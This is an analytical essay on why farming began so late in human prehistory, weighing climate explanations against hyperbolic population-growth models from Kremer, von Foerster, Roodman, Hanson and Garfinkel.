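Suppose a population grows by 1 percent a year when there is plenty of room, and more slowly as it nears the most the land can support. It would go from 1 percent of that limit to 99 percent in about 920 years. At the same rate, even 10,000 people spreading across the whole Old World, with room for one person per square kilometre, would nearly fill it in about 1,400 years. If crowding were enough to cause farming, people should have started farming tens of thousands of years earlier.

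Once farming began, it spread because it can feed more people than foraging can on the same land. Foragers had to adopt it, move away or try to hold out against more numerous neighbours. Farming reached the Atlantic coast of Europe about 4,000 years after it began in western Asia.

Calling farming "mandatory" in the Holocene is still an exaggeration, because foragers in Australia and most of western North America never became farmers before Europeans arrived, and a few peoples gave farming up. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture*, a study of 1,291 traditional societies, found that how much they farmed still depended partly on how well their surroundings had suited the first domesticated species. But Australian and Californian foragers also came to rely more heavily on plants during the Holocene, so these exceptions weaken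 the argument less than they might seem to.

### The previous warm period

The world was also warm from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* lived in Africa and, for some of that time, in what is now Israel, but archaeologists have found no sign of farming. A short-lived experiment could have left no trace, but successful farming would probably have spread and left plenty of evidence. The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation* lists earlier warmings, about 200,000 and 325,000 years ago, and concludes that climate can't have been the only cause.

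One possible explanation for why farming didn't begin in the previous warm period is that the climate was less steady than in the Holocene. Antarctic ice shows a short, sharp peak of warmth in each of the four warm periods before the Holocene, which has had a long plateau instead. But carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years after the most recent of those peaks. Some northern records suggest that the climate of that warm period was highly variable, while others suggest that it was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. If it was stable for those 10,000 years, that was more than twice as long as people in western Asia took to develop farming in the Holocene.

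Richerson and colleagues' main answer in 2001 was that people were not yet mentally or culturally capable of farming. They thought our species might be only about 130,000 years old, so it was reasonable to doubt that its members were fully modern. That doubt is harder to justify now, because the Herto child and the deepest split among living people suggest that modern brains already existed. The brain may still have changed later, since fully round braincases had not yet appeared.

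A better reply is that there were few people and most of them lived in the wrong places for farming to begin. Of the seven regions where farming later began, only sub-Saharan Africa and western Asia are known to have had modern humans during the earlier warm period. In the Holocene, sub-Saharan Africans took up farming later than people in western Asia, so it would not be very surprising if neither region had developed farming in that earlier period.

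People 120,000 years ago also probably knew less about using plants. Foragers beside the Sea of Galilee were already eating many wild plants, including large-seeded grasses, during the last ice age, and the basic tools for processing plants existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene. Nobody has found comparable tools from 120,000 years ago. If small groups often lost skills, this knowledge could have taken a very long time to build up.

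In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd combine the explanations based on knowledge and on the brain, arguing that the capacity for cumulative culture itself evolved over the past several hundred thousand years. Stone tools from 600,000 years ago apparently required inherited knowledge, which suggests that this capacity was already well developed by then, though it could have kept improving.

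The most convincing replies are that there were too few people and that they knew too little. But these replies weaken the original claim, because they imply that a good climate was not enough for farming, even if a bad one could prevent it.

### Stronger seasons and stored food

Matranga thinks the crucial change was in the seasons. By 12,000 years ago, gradual shifts in the Earth's tilt and orbit had made the difference between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Where food was plentiful in one season and scarce in another, people had good reason to store it. They then had to live near their stores, and settled people who handled seeds all year were well placed to discover planting.

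In Matranga's model, a band can live on a hill or move between the hill and a valley. The hill supplies 1 + σ units of food in summer and 1 − σ in winter, where σ (sigma) is the strength of the seasons. The valley has no food in summer but supplies γ (gamma) more units than the hill in winter. If the band settles on the hill and stores food, it can eat one unit in each season. The table uses γ = 0.2.

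| Way of life | Summer food | Winter food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, mild seasons (σ = 0.3) | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Moving, strong seasons (σ = 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Settled, with stored food | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

An extra meal is worth more to hungry people than to well-fed ones. Matranga represents this by adding the logarithms of the two seasons' food, so the band chooses the option with the higher product of the two amounts. When seasonal differences are mild, the product is 1.17 for moving and 1 for settling, so the band keeps moving. When they are strong, the product for moving falls to 0.96, and the band settles, giving up 9 percent of its yearly food to avoid a hungry winter. In general, settling is better when σ² is greater than γ(1 + σ).

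The model predicts that early farmers ate less than foragers but went hungry less often, and their skeletons fit this prediction fairly well. Farmers were usually shorter than the foragers before them. They also tended to have fewer Harris lines, marks in the long bones that form when a child's growth stops and then catches up. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers averaged 165 centimetres in height and 11 Harris lines, while the first farmers were about three centimetres shorter and averaged four lines. The number of lines fell clearly in five of the seven comparisons Matranga cites.

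Matranga then compared the dates of farming around the world with simulations of past climate. Farming tended to start about 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier where the difference between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger. In any 500-year period, the estimated chance that people in a particular place would invent farming was about 1 in 2,600 in places with average seasonal differences and 1 in 77 in places with the largest. The estimated chances are based on only seven inventions of farming, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Matranga left out places that never adopted farming.

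The archaeological evidence is mixed as well. In Mexico, people began growing some crops before they settled down and stored food, the reverse of the expected order. Richerson and colleagues also doubt that ice-age seasons were milder, because fossil beetles suggest the opposite. But beetles are a poor guide to winter temperatures.

The previous warm period is as much a problem for Matranga's explanation as for Richerson and colleagues'. About 127,000 years ago, the seasonal contrast in northern sunlight was even stronger than at the start of the Holocene, yet nobody farmed. Stronger seasons could still help explain why farming began earlier in some regions than in others.

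### A moderately changeable climate

*Climatic Fluctuations and the Diffusion of Agriculture* (Ashraf and Michalopoulos, 2013) suggests that a moderately changeable climate helped people become farmers. Foragers in a perfectly steady climate have little reason to try new foods, while extreme changes destroy the plants and animals they might learn to use. Moderate changes encourage them to experiment, and what they learn makes farming easier to adopt when it arrives from elsewhere.

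Ashraf and Michalopoulos found that, across 97 countries, farming began earliest where temperatures were moderately variable. The effect was modest. In their fullest analysis, a country whose temperature variability was about 2.7°C above or below the optimum for early farming took up farming roughly 600 years later than a country at the optimum.

The study had to use temperatures from the twentieth century. The pattern of variability across 45 countries, mostly in Europe, had hardly changed since 1500, but that is weak evidence that it was the same during the ice age. The study also compares places, so it can't show why farming began so late everywhere. Its results don't contradict Richerson and colleagues, who think the ice-age climate was much too variable for farming.

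Matranga tested both ideas on 750 archaeological sites in Europe and western Asia. Farming generally began earlier where seasons were stronger, even after accounting for changes from year to year. Both kinds of variation could have mattered, but their effects are hard to separate because the two tend to occur in the same places.

### Fewer large animals and poorer health

The essay in The Conversation argues that people farmed because they had killed off the large animals they used to hunt. Polynesian farmers mostly gave up farming when they reached New Zealand and found plenty of large flightless birds, which suggests that farming can be unattractive where hunting is good.

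The loss of large game is a poor general explanation for the start of farming. Australia lost most of its largest animals more than 40,000 years ago, but its people remained foragers. Africa lost relatively few, and farming still began there independently. The loss of game may have encouraged farming in some regions, but it was not enough to cause farming and was not always necessary.

Farming also had drawbacks. The first farmers were shorter than foragers and had more joint disease, and they had to work for months before they could eat what they grew. People could have understood how plants grow and still preferred to hunt, in which case the absence of farming is poor evidence of low intelligence. These drawbacks don't explain the timing, though, because farming presumably looked no better to a forager 12,000 years ago than 50,000 years ago, unless the climate or the supply of game had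 changed.

### How much of the delay can climate explain?

If nobody could farm outside the warm periods, climate explains most of the delay between modern brains and farming. The delay probably lasted 123,000 to 148,000 years, and farming would have been impossible for all but about 15,000 of those years. The absence of farming during the cold periods would therefore not be evidence about how intelligent people were.

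The failure to farm during the previous warm period still needs explaining, but the 15,000 years it lasted is not an extraordinarily long time to go without farming. Even in the Holocene, people in Japan lived in villages and made large amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but advanced farming arrived only about 2,500 years ago, with rice from the mainland.

Whether people can farm in a given climate also depends on what they know. Modern farmers have irrigation, selectively bred crops and long-distance trade, so they could probably grow some food in ice-age conditions. More inventive foragers might have found a way to farm then too. This is one reason the climate explanation doesn't settle whether humans were only barely clever enough to build a civilisation.

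Climate also explains much less of the delay if dominance began with the extinctions in Australia about 50,000 years ago, because people reached Australia during the ice age and without farming. Something other than a lack of farmland must then account for the 85,000 to 110,000 years before that, and small populations that kept losing skills are a more likely cause.

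## Is a long slow start what accelerating growth predicts?

Small populations and slow progress may have caused each other. If more people make more discoveries, and discoveries let the land feed more people, a small population grows very slowly at first, then faster as it gets bigger. This can happen without any change in people's mental abilities. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that economists have usually used growth theories of this kind to study the slow progress of early modern humans.

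In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose there were 1 million people in 300,000 BCE and 8.3 billion today. Exponential growth would have produced nearly 6 billion people by 10,000 BCE, around the time farming began. Hyperbolic growth would have produced about 25 million. The usual estimate is 4 million, so the real population grew even more slowly at first than the hyperbolic path, but was much closer to it than to the exponential one.

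### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer collected population estimates going back a million years. The table gives a few of them, with the growth rate over the period after each date and the doubling time at that rate.

| Date | People (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BCE | 1 | 0.0004% | 158,000 |
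| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 |
| Year 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |

The oldest figures are little more than guesses. The 1 million comes from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres. His estimate also counts every kind of human alive at the time. But growth was clearly extremely slow for most of prehistory and much faster later.

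Kremer explains the speed-up with a model that has four steps:

1. People produce what they need from a fixed amount of land. Total output is A × P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is the population and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling the people on the same land therefore less than doubles the output, and each person gets less.
2. When people have more than they need to get by, the population grows until they don't. Income stays at subsistence, and better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. If α is two-thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people. In general, the growth rate of P is 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A.
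3. Everyone has the same chance of making a discovery, however many other people there are, and everyone can use the result. The growth rate of technology is therefore gP, where g measures discoveries per person.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 make the growth rate of the population equal to cP, where c = g/(1 − α). The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population: dP/dt = cP².

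*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) explains why population growth is proportional to the square of the population. If the population grows from 10 million to 100 million, there are ten times as many possible inventors. In the paper's simplified account, technology must also be about ten times as productive, or it couldn't support so many people. Ten times as many inventors are each improving technology that is already ten times as productive, so the population adds 100 times as many people a year.

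The equation is easiest to solve by looking at 1/P, which is the amount of land per person if all the land counts as one unit. Under Kremer's assumptions, this falls by the same amount, c, every year. If P₀ is the starting population, then after t years:

1/P = 1/P₀ − ct

Turning this upside down gives the population itself:

P(t) = P₀ / (1 − cP₀t)

Land per person reaches zero, and the population becomes infinite, when t = 1/(cP₀). That can't happen, but the date marks roughly when the curve becomes almost vertical.

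Step 3 depends on any number of people being able to use an idea at once, unlike a plough, which only one family can use at a time. Kremer counts the whole world's population because fire, iron tools and tame dogs had thousands of years to spread. This is a big assumption for the early part of the delay. Powell and colleagues' simulations suggested that skill depends on how many people a learner can reach, and Korotayev and Malkov think a large connected population first formed in western Asia around 10,000 BCE.

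### Half the wait comes before the first doubling

The population has doubled when the denominator, 1 − cP₀t, has fallen from 1 to 1/2. This happens at t = 1/(2cP₀), halfway to the time when the curve becomes vertical. Each later doubling takes half of the remaining time.

Suppose a population starts at 1 million and c has the value that makes the whole wait 300,000 years.

| Population | Years since the start | Share of the wait already past |
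|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| 2 million | 150,000 | 50% |
| 4 million | 225,000 | 75% |
| 10 million | 270,000 | 90% |
| 100 million | 297,000 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 299,700 | 99.9% |

During the first 150,000 years, this population gains an average of about seven people a year worldwide. Both c and the people's abilities are the same in the first row as in the last, but anyone who studied the population during those years would reasonably conclude that nothing was happening and that its members lacked whatever it takes to become powerful.

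This is very similar to the real timeline, in which 96 percent of the species' history had passed before anyone farmed and 99.9 percent before industry. Hyperbolic growth can produce such a timeline without any change in the underlying process, even though it looks as if something must have changed near the end.

### How much life came before farming?

In Kremer's model, progress depends on the number of person-years lived (one person living for one year is one person-year) rather than the number of years that pass. A thousand people make as many discoveries in one year as one person would in a thousand years.

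His table makes it possible to estimate the total person-years lived during most of the delay. Between 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, the population rose from 1 million to 3.34 million. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 1.9 million, which makes about 530 billion person-years over those 275,000 years. Between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE, the population averaged about 3.7 million, which adds 55 billion over 15,000 years. The total is roughly 600 billion.

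Humans lived about as many person-years in the 290,000 years before farming as today's 8.3 billion people live in about 70 years, or one modern lifetime. Even if the estimates of early populations are ten times too low, the total would equal only about 700 years at today's population.

The comparison makes the absence of farming and cities much less surprising, but it treats many people working at the same time as equal to a few people working for a very long time. If some discoveries depend on earlier ones, extra people can't replace the missing years.

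The same calculation also shows that Kremer's simplest model is incomplete. The 11,500 years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 contain nearly 600 billion person-years, about as many as the whole period before. If c had stayed constant, the population should have grown by the same factor in both periods, but it grew fourfold in the earlier one and more than a hundredfold in the later one. Each person-year therefore produced much less lasting growth before farming, perhaps because of the ice-age climate or because small groups kept losing what they learned.

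### Where intelligence enters the model

Intelligence affects g, the number of discoveries per person. Kremer writes of people "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas, and more intelligent people presumably have more of them. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* describes a related model in which the equivalent quantity explicitly represents a person's average creative ability.

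Since c is proportional to g, doubling the number of discoveries per person halves the wait, 1/(cP₀). Doubling the starting population halves it too. In the example, either change reduces the wait from 300,000 years to 150,000, and both together reduce it to 75,000.

Suppose two species on separate planets each start with a million members. One takes 300,000 years to reach the vertical part of its growth curve. Members of the other make twice as many discoveries each, so it gets there in 150,000 years. At that point, the slower species has only 2 million members and still lives much as it always has. The faster species is overwhelmingly more powerful, even though its members are only twice as inventive and it also spent 150,000 years with little to show for its intelligence.

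A long delay is therefore compatible with steep returns to intelligence, because differences in ability can have a very large effect by changing how soon growth accelerates.

However, the model can't establish that returns to intelligence are steep, because it contains no rule for how many more discoveries a cleverer person makes. If doubling thinking ability multiplied discoveries by eight, the 300,000-year wait would shrink to 37,500 years, but if it increased discoveries by only 10 percent, the wait would still be about 273,000 years. The history of a single species can at best give an estimate of c for that species, and many combinations of brainpower and circumstances could have produced the same value.

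Kremer's model also leaves out changes in people's abilities, although his data begin a million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that brains have grown from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over those million years. With two colleagues, he added a second feedback to the model, in which a larger population has more mutations, so traits that help people innovate evolve faster.

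In that version, further improvements in people's abilities contribute less and less to the acceleration, and the growing number of people eventually accounts for nearly all of it, because each new person brings more ideas than an ancestor did but no more mutations. The level of ability still matters, since a more innovative population grows much faster at any given size. A late speed-up therefore can't show whether people's mental abilities changed, because it could happen either way.

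### What if people also forget?

Henrich's model of copying suggested that small groups can lose skills as well as fail to gain them. Kremer notes in a footnote that if technology wears away, a small enough population may stagnate or even die out. He thought this could matter for a place like Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose few inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. He didn't think it mattered much for the world as a whole.

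Losing knowledge could make the delay much longer. Suppose that in the 300,000-year example, people also lose knowledge at a steady rate that at first cancels nine-tenths of the growth from new discoveries. The wait then rises to about 770,000 years. If the losses cancelled all of the growth, the wait would never end.

Forgetting also makes intelligence more valuable. With those losses, doubling the number of discoveries per person cuts the wait from about 770,000 years to about 200,000. Without them, it would only halve the wait. Doubling the starting population has the same effect. When progress only just exceeds loss, a small advantage strongly affects how soon a species takes off, or whether it does at all.

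Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a more complicated model in which population, technology, equipment and education each help the others grow. He ran it twice with the same starting population, but with 0.03117 units each of technology, equipment and education in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy barely changed for a very long time and then grew explosively, while the second, which started with 0.3 percent less of each, slowly declined.

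### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot noticed this acceleration in population growth before Kremer did. In *Doomsday* (1960), they contrasted humans with fruit flies in a milk bottle. As the flies become more crowded, they compete for food and their population grows more slowly. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger human population may be better at overcoming the dangers of nature and may grow faster.

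They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Here N is the number of people, and the exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly Kremer's curve. The formula's typical error was only about 7 percent. It predicted that the population would become infinite late in 2026, and they chose Friday 13 November as the day. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

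They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population figures of their own time.

Korotayev and Malkov explain that the date was partly a joke, because the real implication was that the pattern would soon have to end. It began to end within a few years. For 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the true number.

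The formula is fitted only to data from the last 2,000 years, but extrapolating it back to 300,000 BCE gives about 670,000 people, reasonably close to Deevey's 1 million. For 10,000 BCE it gives 16 million, four times Kremer's figure. The formula thus implies that the human population stayed very small for a very long time in prehistory.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to account for the plagues, wars and lucky inventions that smooth curves leave out. He studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it a better guide to the capacity for innovation than population. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each, about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019.

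Stripped of its technical details, his model is:

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Y is gross world product, and s sets how readily output turns into further growth. B is how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output, and δ (delta) covers steady gains or losses from other causes, such as equipment wearing out. If B is zero, the growth rate does not depend on output, and growth is exponential. In Kremer's simplest model of population, the equivalent of B is 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

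With B at 0.55, the slow start is less extreme. Ignoring δ and the shocks, about a third of the wait comes before the first doubling, instead of half. Intelligence and numbers are also no longer interchangeable. Doubling s, which should rise with the number of discoveries each person makes, still halves the wait, but doubling the starting size shortens it by only about a third. If Roodman's estimate is right, Kremer's simplest model somewhat understates the value of intelligence relative to numbers.

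The shocks have lasting effects. An epidemic, for example, reduces output, which slows innovation and can delay later inventions by centuries. Roodman included these effects in his model with stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to model share prices. He fitted the model to historical data, then used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, shows 20 of the simulated histories. All start from the real output of 10,000 BCE and follow the same rules. One reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others have not reached it by 5000 CE. Across all the simulated histories, the median date for infinite output is 1527. When Roodman started instead from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, give or take about 16 years.

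The real world was therefore about five centuries behind the median history, a small gap over 12,000 years. The spread among the simulated histories is more relevant to the delay. People are equally capable in all of them, yet some histories take off at least 8,000 years before others, purely through luck. Even a perfect measurement of how long our own species took would therefore be only a rough guide to how inventive its members were.

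Roodman's main series begins after farming had started, so his model describes the acceleration from the first farmers to the present and covers the 290,000 years before that only by extrapolation. But when he included estimates back to 1 million BCE, humanity had a 97.8 percent chance of never taking off from that date in the fitted model. Of 99 simulated histories, 98 faded away.

Roodman suggests two explanations for this. Humans may have been very lucky, and we can discuss the question only because they were. Or the model may be too simple to cover such a long period, and he accepts that it surely is. He prefers the shorter series partly because he dates language to 40,000–50,000 years ago and thinks technology worked differently before that. But the shared ancestry of living people suggests that language is considerably older. His argument is therefore a weak reason for starting in 10,000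 BCE, and the poor quality of the earlier estimates is a better one.

If the longer series is even roughly right, a delay of hundreds of thousands of years needs no special explanation, and it is more surprising that the delay ended at all.

### Why the population never becomes infinite

The predicted date of infinity depends heavily on the data. Korotayev and Malkov calculated that someone using only economic output from the years 1 to 1973 would have predicted 23 July 2005. When Roodman fitted his model to population instead of output, the median date moved from 2047 to 2175. A prediction of infinity means that something the model leaves out must become important before that date.

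Kremer identified one such factor. His simple model assumes that the population immediately catches up with technology, which is reasonable when technology improves by a tiny fraction of a percent a year. But people can have only so many children, so once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise above subsistence. People in richer societies tend to have smaller families, so the fuller version of his model predicts that population growth will eventually slow. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

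Output can go on accelerating after population growth slows, but not to infinity. Roodman gives three reasons:

- Real inventions take time to make and to spread. In his simplest illustration, which moves forward one generation at a time, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and the next step would be 1,764. The numbers become enormous but are always finite. Infinity appears only when the steps are infinitely small and every invention reaches everyone immediately.
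- Production uses energy and natural resources, which are limited. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse.
- People change their behaviour when circumstances change, whereas the model keeps their habits of saving and investing fixed.

Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests and could either surge or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another surge.

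These limits barely affect the slow start. In the 300,000-year example, the population passes 1 billion only 300 years before the curve becomes vertical, so a limit that stops growth after that point changes the length of the slow start by about 0.1%.

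## How well does accelerating growth fit prehistory?

The 1960 doomsday formula offers a simple test of hyperbolic growth because von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it only to the last 2,000 years. If the same process also operated in prehistory, the formula should roughly match prehistoric populations. The table compares it with Kremer's population estimates.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Kremer (millions) |
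|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BCE | 0.67 | 1 |
| 25,000 BCE | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 BCE | 16 | 4 |
| 5000 BCE | 28 | 5 |
| 1000 BCE | 64 | 50 |
| Year 1 | 95 | 170 |

According to the formula, the population should have grown 24-fold between 300,000 and 10,000 BCE, but in Kremer's estimates it grew only fourfold. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, the formula gives a sixfold increase, while Kremer's estimates show a 42-fold one. Before farming, the real population apparently grew more slowly than the formula predicts, and afterwards it grew much faster.

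Kremer mentions that some people put the population in 10,000 BCE at 10 million, which would make the earlier increase tenfold. That is still less than half the increase the formula implies.

### A burst of growth among early farmers

Kremer's model also allows a more direct test. Since 1/P should fall every year by c, the growth rate per million people, two population estimates are enough to calculate c for the period between them:

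c = (1/P at the start − 1/P at the end) / number of years

| Period | Population (millions) | c (% a year per million people) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BCE | 1 to 4 | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 BCE–year 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.0024 |
| Year 1–1600 | 170 to 545 | 0.00025 |
| 1600–1960 | 545 to 3,019 | 0.00042 |

The value of c for ice-age foragers is almost the same as for the years 1 to 1600. Between those two periods, c was more than nine times as high. Even if 10 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, c would have been about three times as high.

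Farming is the obvious explanation. It took thousands of years to spread, and each region that adopted it could support more people, so this one invention could have kept the world's population rising for a long time without many further discoveries. Kremer's simple model doesn't allow for a single invention with such a large effect.

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, found a similar break in a different set of population estimates. He needed one hyperbola for 10,000 to 500 BCE and a much slower one for the period after 500 CE, with c about 6.5 times higher in the first. The first curve would have reached infinity in about 103 BCE, but growth slowed instead.

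In a later book, *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), Nielsen fits three successive hyperbolas to all of human prehistory and history, and concludes that growth never stagnated. But fitting a separate curve to each era doesn't explain why one era gave way to the next, and an explanation of the delay has to do that.

### Hanson's three periods of steady growth

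The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rival model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He argued that growth was roughly exponential for very long periods and sped up only when a new way of life took over. He used estimates of world economic output over two million years, though for most of that time these are estimates of population.

| Way of life | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
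|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model treats the change from farming to industry as so gradual that it was still under way. A simpler version with four periods gives doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, but Hanson finds it hard to match the period with the 58-year doubling time to any real way of life.

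The simpler version adds up separate economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy can start out tiny and go unnoticed for a long time before it overtakes the others. In this version, farming overtook hunting in about 4700 BCE. Because the farming economy doubled every 860 years until then, it would have been about a seventieth of the size of the hunting economy in 10,000 BCE, and would have supported a single person in about 24,000 BCE.

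The model can't be literally true any further back than that. Roodman objects that it implies the growth behind every later revolution was already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. Hanson suggests a more realistic interpretation, in which a new way of life becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming took over, which took two million years at 224,000 years per doubling.

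On this view, the delay ended because people discovered farming, not because knowledge in general had been building up faster and faster. The length of the delay would then mostly reflect how hard it was to start farming, which depended on climate and local plants as well as inventiveness. The delay's length would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly people could make other discoveries.

Hanson's model does better than the 1960 formula on the backward test. Its doubling time of 224,000 years gives a 2.5-fold increase between 300,000 and 10,000 BCE, fairly close to Kremer's fourfold increase. Over the whole two million years, the model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single hyperbola.

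But Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three, so his model should fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson also had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE: 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. Neither falls within the last 300,000 years, so they can't show whether growth was steady during the delay or whether it changed when *Homo sapiens* appeared.

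In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson acknowledges that the model implies fairly smooth growth in foragers' capabilities, interrupted only by rare disasters. The African record, with its lost techniques and long gaps, doesn't look smooth. However, a few thousand years of lost skills might make little difference to an economy that took 224,000 years to double.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the data

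In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the evidence is too poor to show that growth was accelerating before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The reasoning may also be circular, because historians without population counts often rely on their own ideas about how populations grow. A model that matches their estimates may only be matching those ideas. Different estimates can also agree and still be wrong, a point made in a discussion of long-run output estimates on the site Equitable Growth.

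Kremer anticipated part of this objection. Most of his figures came from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who seemed to think that populations jumped after major inventions and then levelled off. Any bias from this should therefore count against his model of smooth acceleration. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't make the figures more accurate. The burst of growth after farming began may also partly reflect McEvedy and Jones's assumption that inventions caused such jumps.

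Garfinkel also re-estimated b, the population equivalent of Roodman's B (0 for exponential growth, 1 for Kremer's simple model). Kremer's most flexible estimate, using data up to 1960, was 1.22. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, Garfinkel got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth. His estimate was clearly above zero only when he added figures from about 1750 onwards.

Giving longer periods more weight, as Kremer did, made b clearly positive much earlier. But that result depended mostly on one growth figure, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Garfinkel points out that if the population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2 percent a year, the same test would still give a b above zero. So a positive result for the whole of history doesn't show whether growth accelerated gradually or changed suddenly once.

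Tests of this kind can also barely detect the delay. A fourfold increase over 290,000 years is an average growth rate of 0.0005 percent a year, and a 24-fold increase is 0.0011 percent. Kremer's method measures errors by their absolute size, so the difference between these rates has almost no effect on the result. His model can therefore pass the test even if it is badly wrong about how the population grew before farming.

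### Replies to Garfinkel

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 were unreliable, but he still thought that growth must have sped up. If the population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, far more than anyone believes. But if it only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100, which is much more plausible. Whether growth sped up between the first farmers and the Industrial Revolution therefore depends heavily on how many people were alive in the year 1.

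The same kind of calculation gives a much firmer result for the period before farming. Even if the population had grown from two people in 300,000 BCE to 10 million in 10,000 BCE, it would have doubled only about 22 times, or once every 13,000 years. On Kremer's figures, it then doubled about every 1,900 years until the year 1. No plausible error in the data could remove this difference, so growth must have sped up around the start of farming. The data can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

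Christiano prefers the gradual explanation partly because it is simpler. Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit to the data less impressive. Garfinkel replies that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow in quite different ways. Foragers who move around can't accumulate many possessions, for example, and he suspects that evolution and climate explain most of their population changes. If he is right, there may have been no steady trend before farming for either model to explain.

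Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, argued in the same discussion that any one invention adds less and less to growth as it reaches everyone who can use it. In his account, growth looks smooth when inventions come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. This helps to reconcile the two views, since prehistory could have been a series of separate advances, too widely spaced to build on each other quickly.

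Roodman replied that it matters whether b is above 0, not whether it equals 1, because any positive value means accelerating growth. Garfinkel agreed. Holden Karnofsky, who had used accelerating growth in his arguments about AI, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair for the last 12,000 years but too generous for the 290,000 years before that.

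### Where Roodman's model goes wrong

Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to one date and forecasting output at the next. If the model were right, actual output should be spread evenly across the range of forecasts, with some values high, some low and no long runs of either.

Roodman's model missed in the same direction several times in a row. World output in 1820 was higher than about 95 percent of the forecasts based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those forecasts included the earlier surge. All four results since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. Roodman concludes that his model can't fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution, and he is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes.

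These tests don't cover the delay, because his main series starts in 10,000 BCE. But if a smooth curve with random shocks fails for the centuries with the best records, there is little reason to trust it for the ice age.

Growth could accelerate again even if it has not followed a smooth curve. Hanson calculated that if the next acceleration were as large as previous ones, the economy would start doubling about every two weeks.

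### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's best evidence that population affects technology comes from several regions that rising seas cut off from each other almost completely at the end of the last ice age. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

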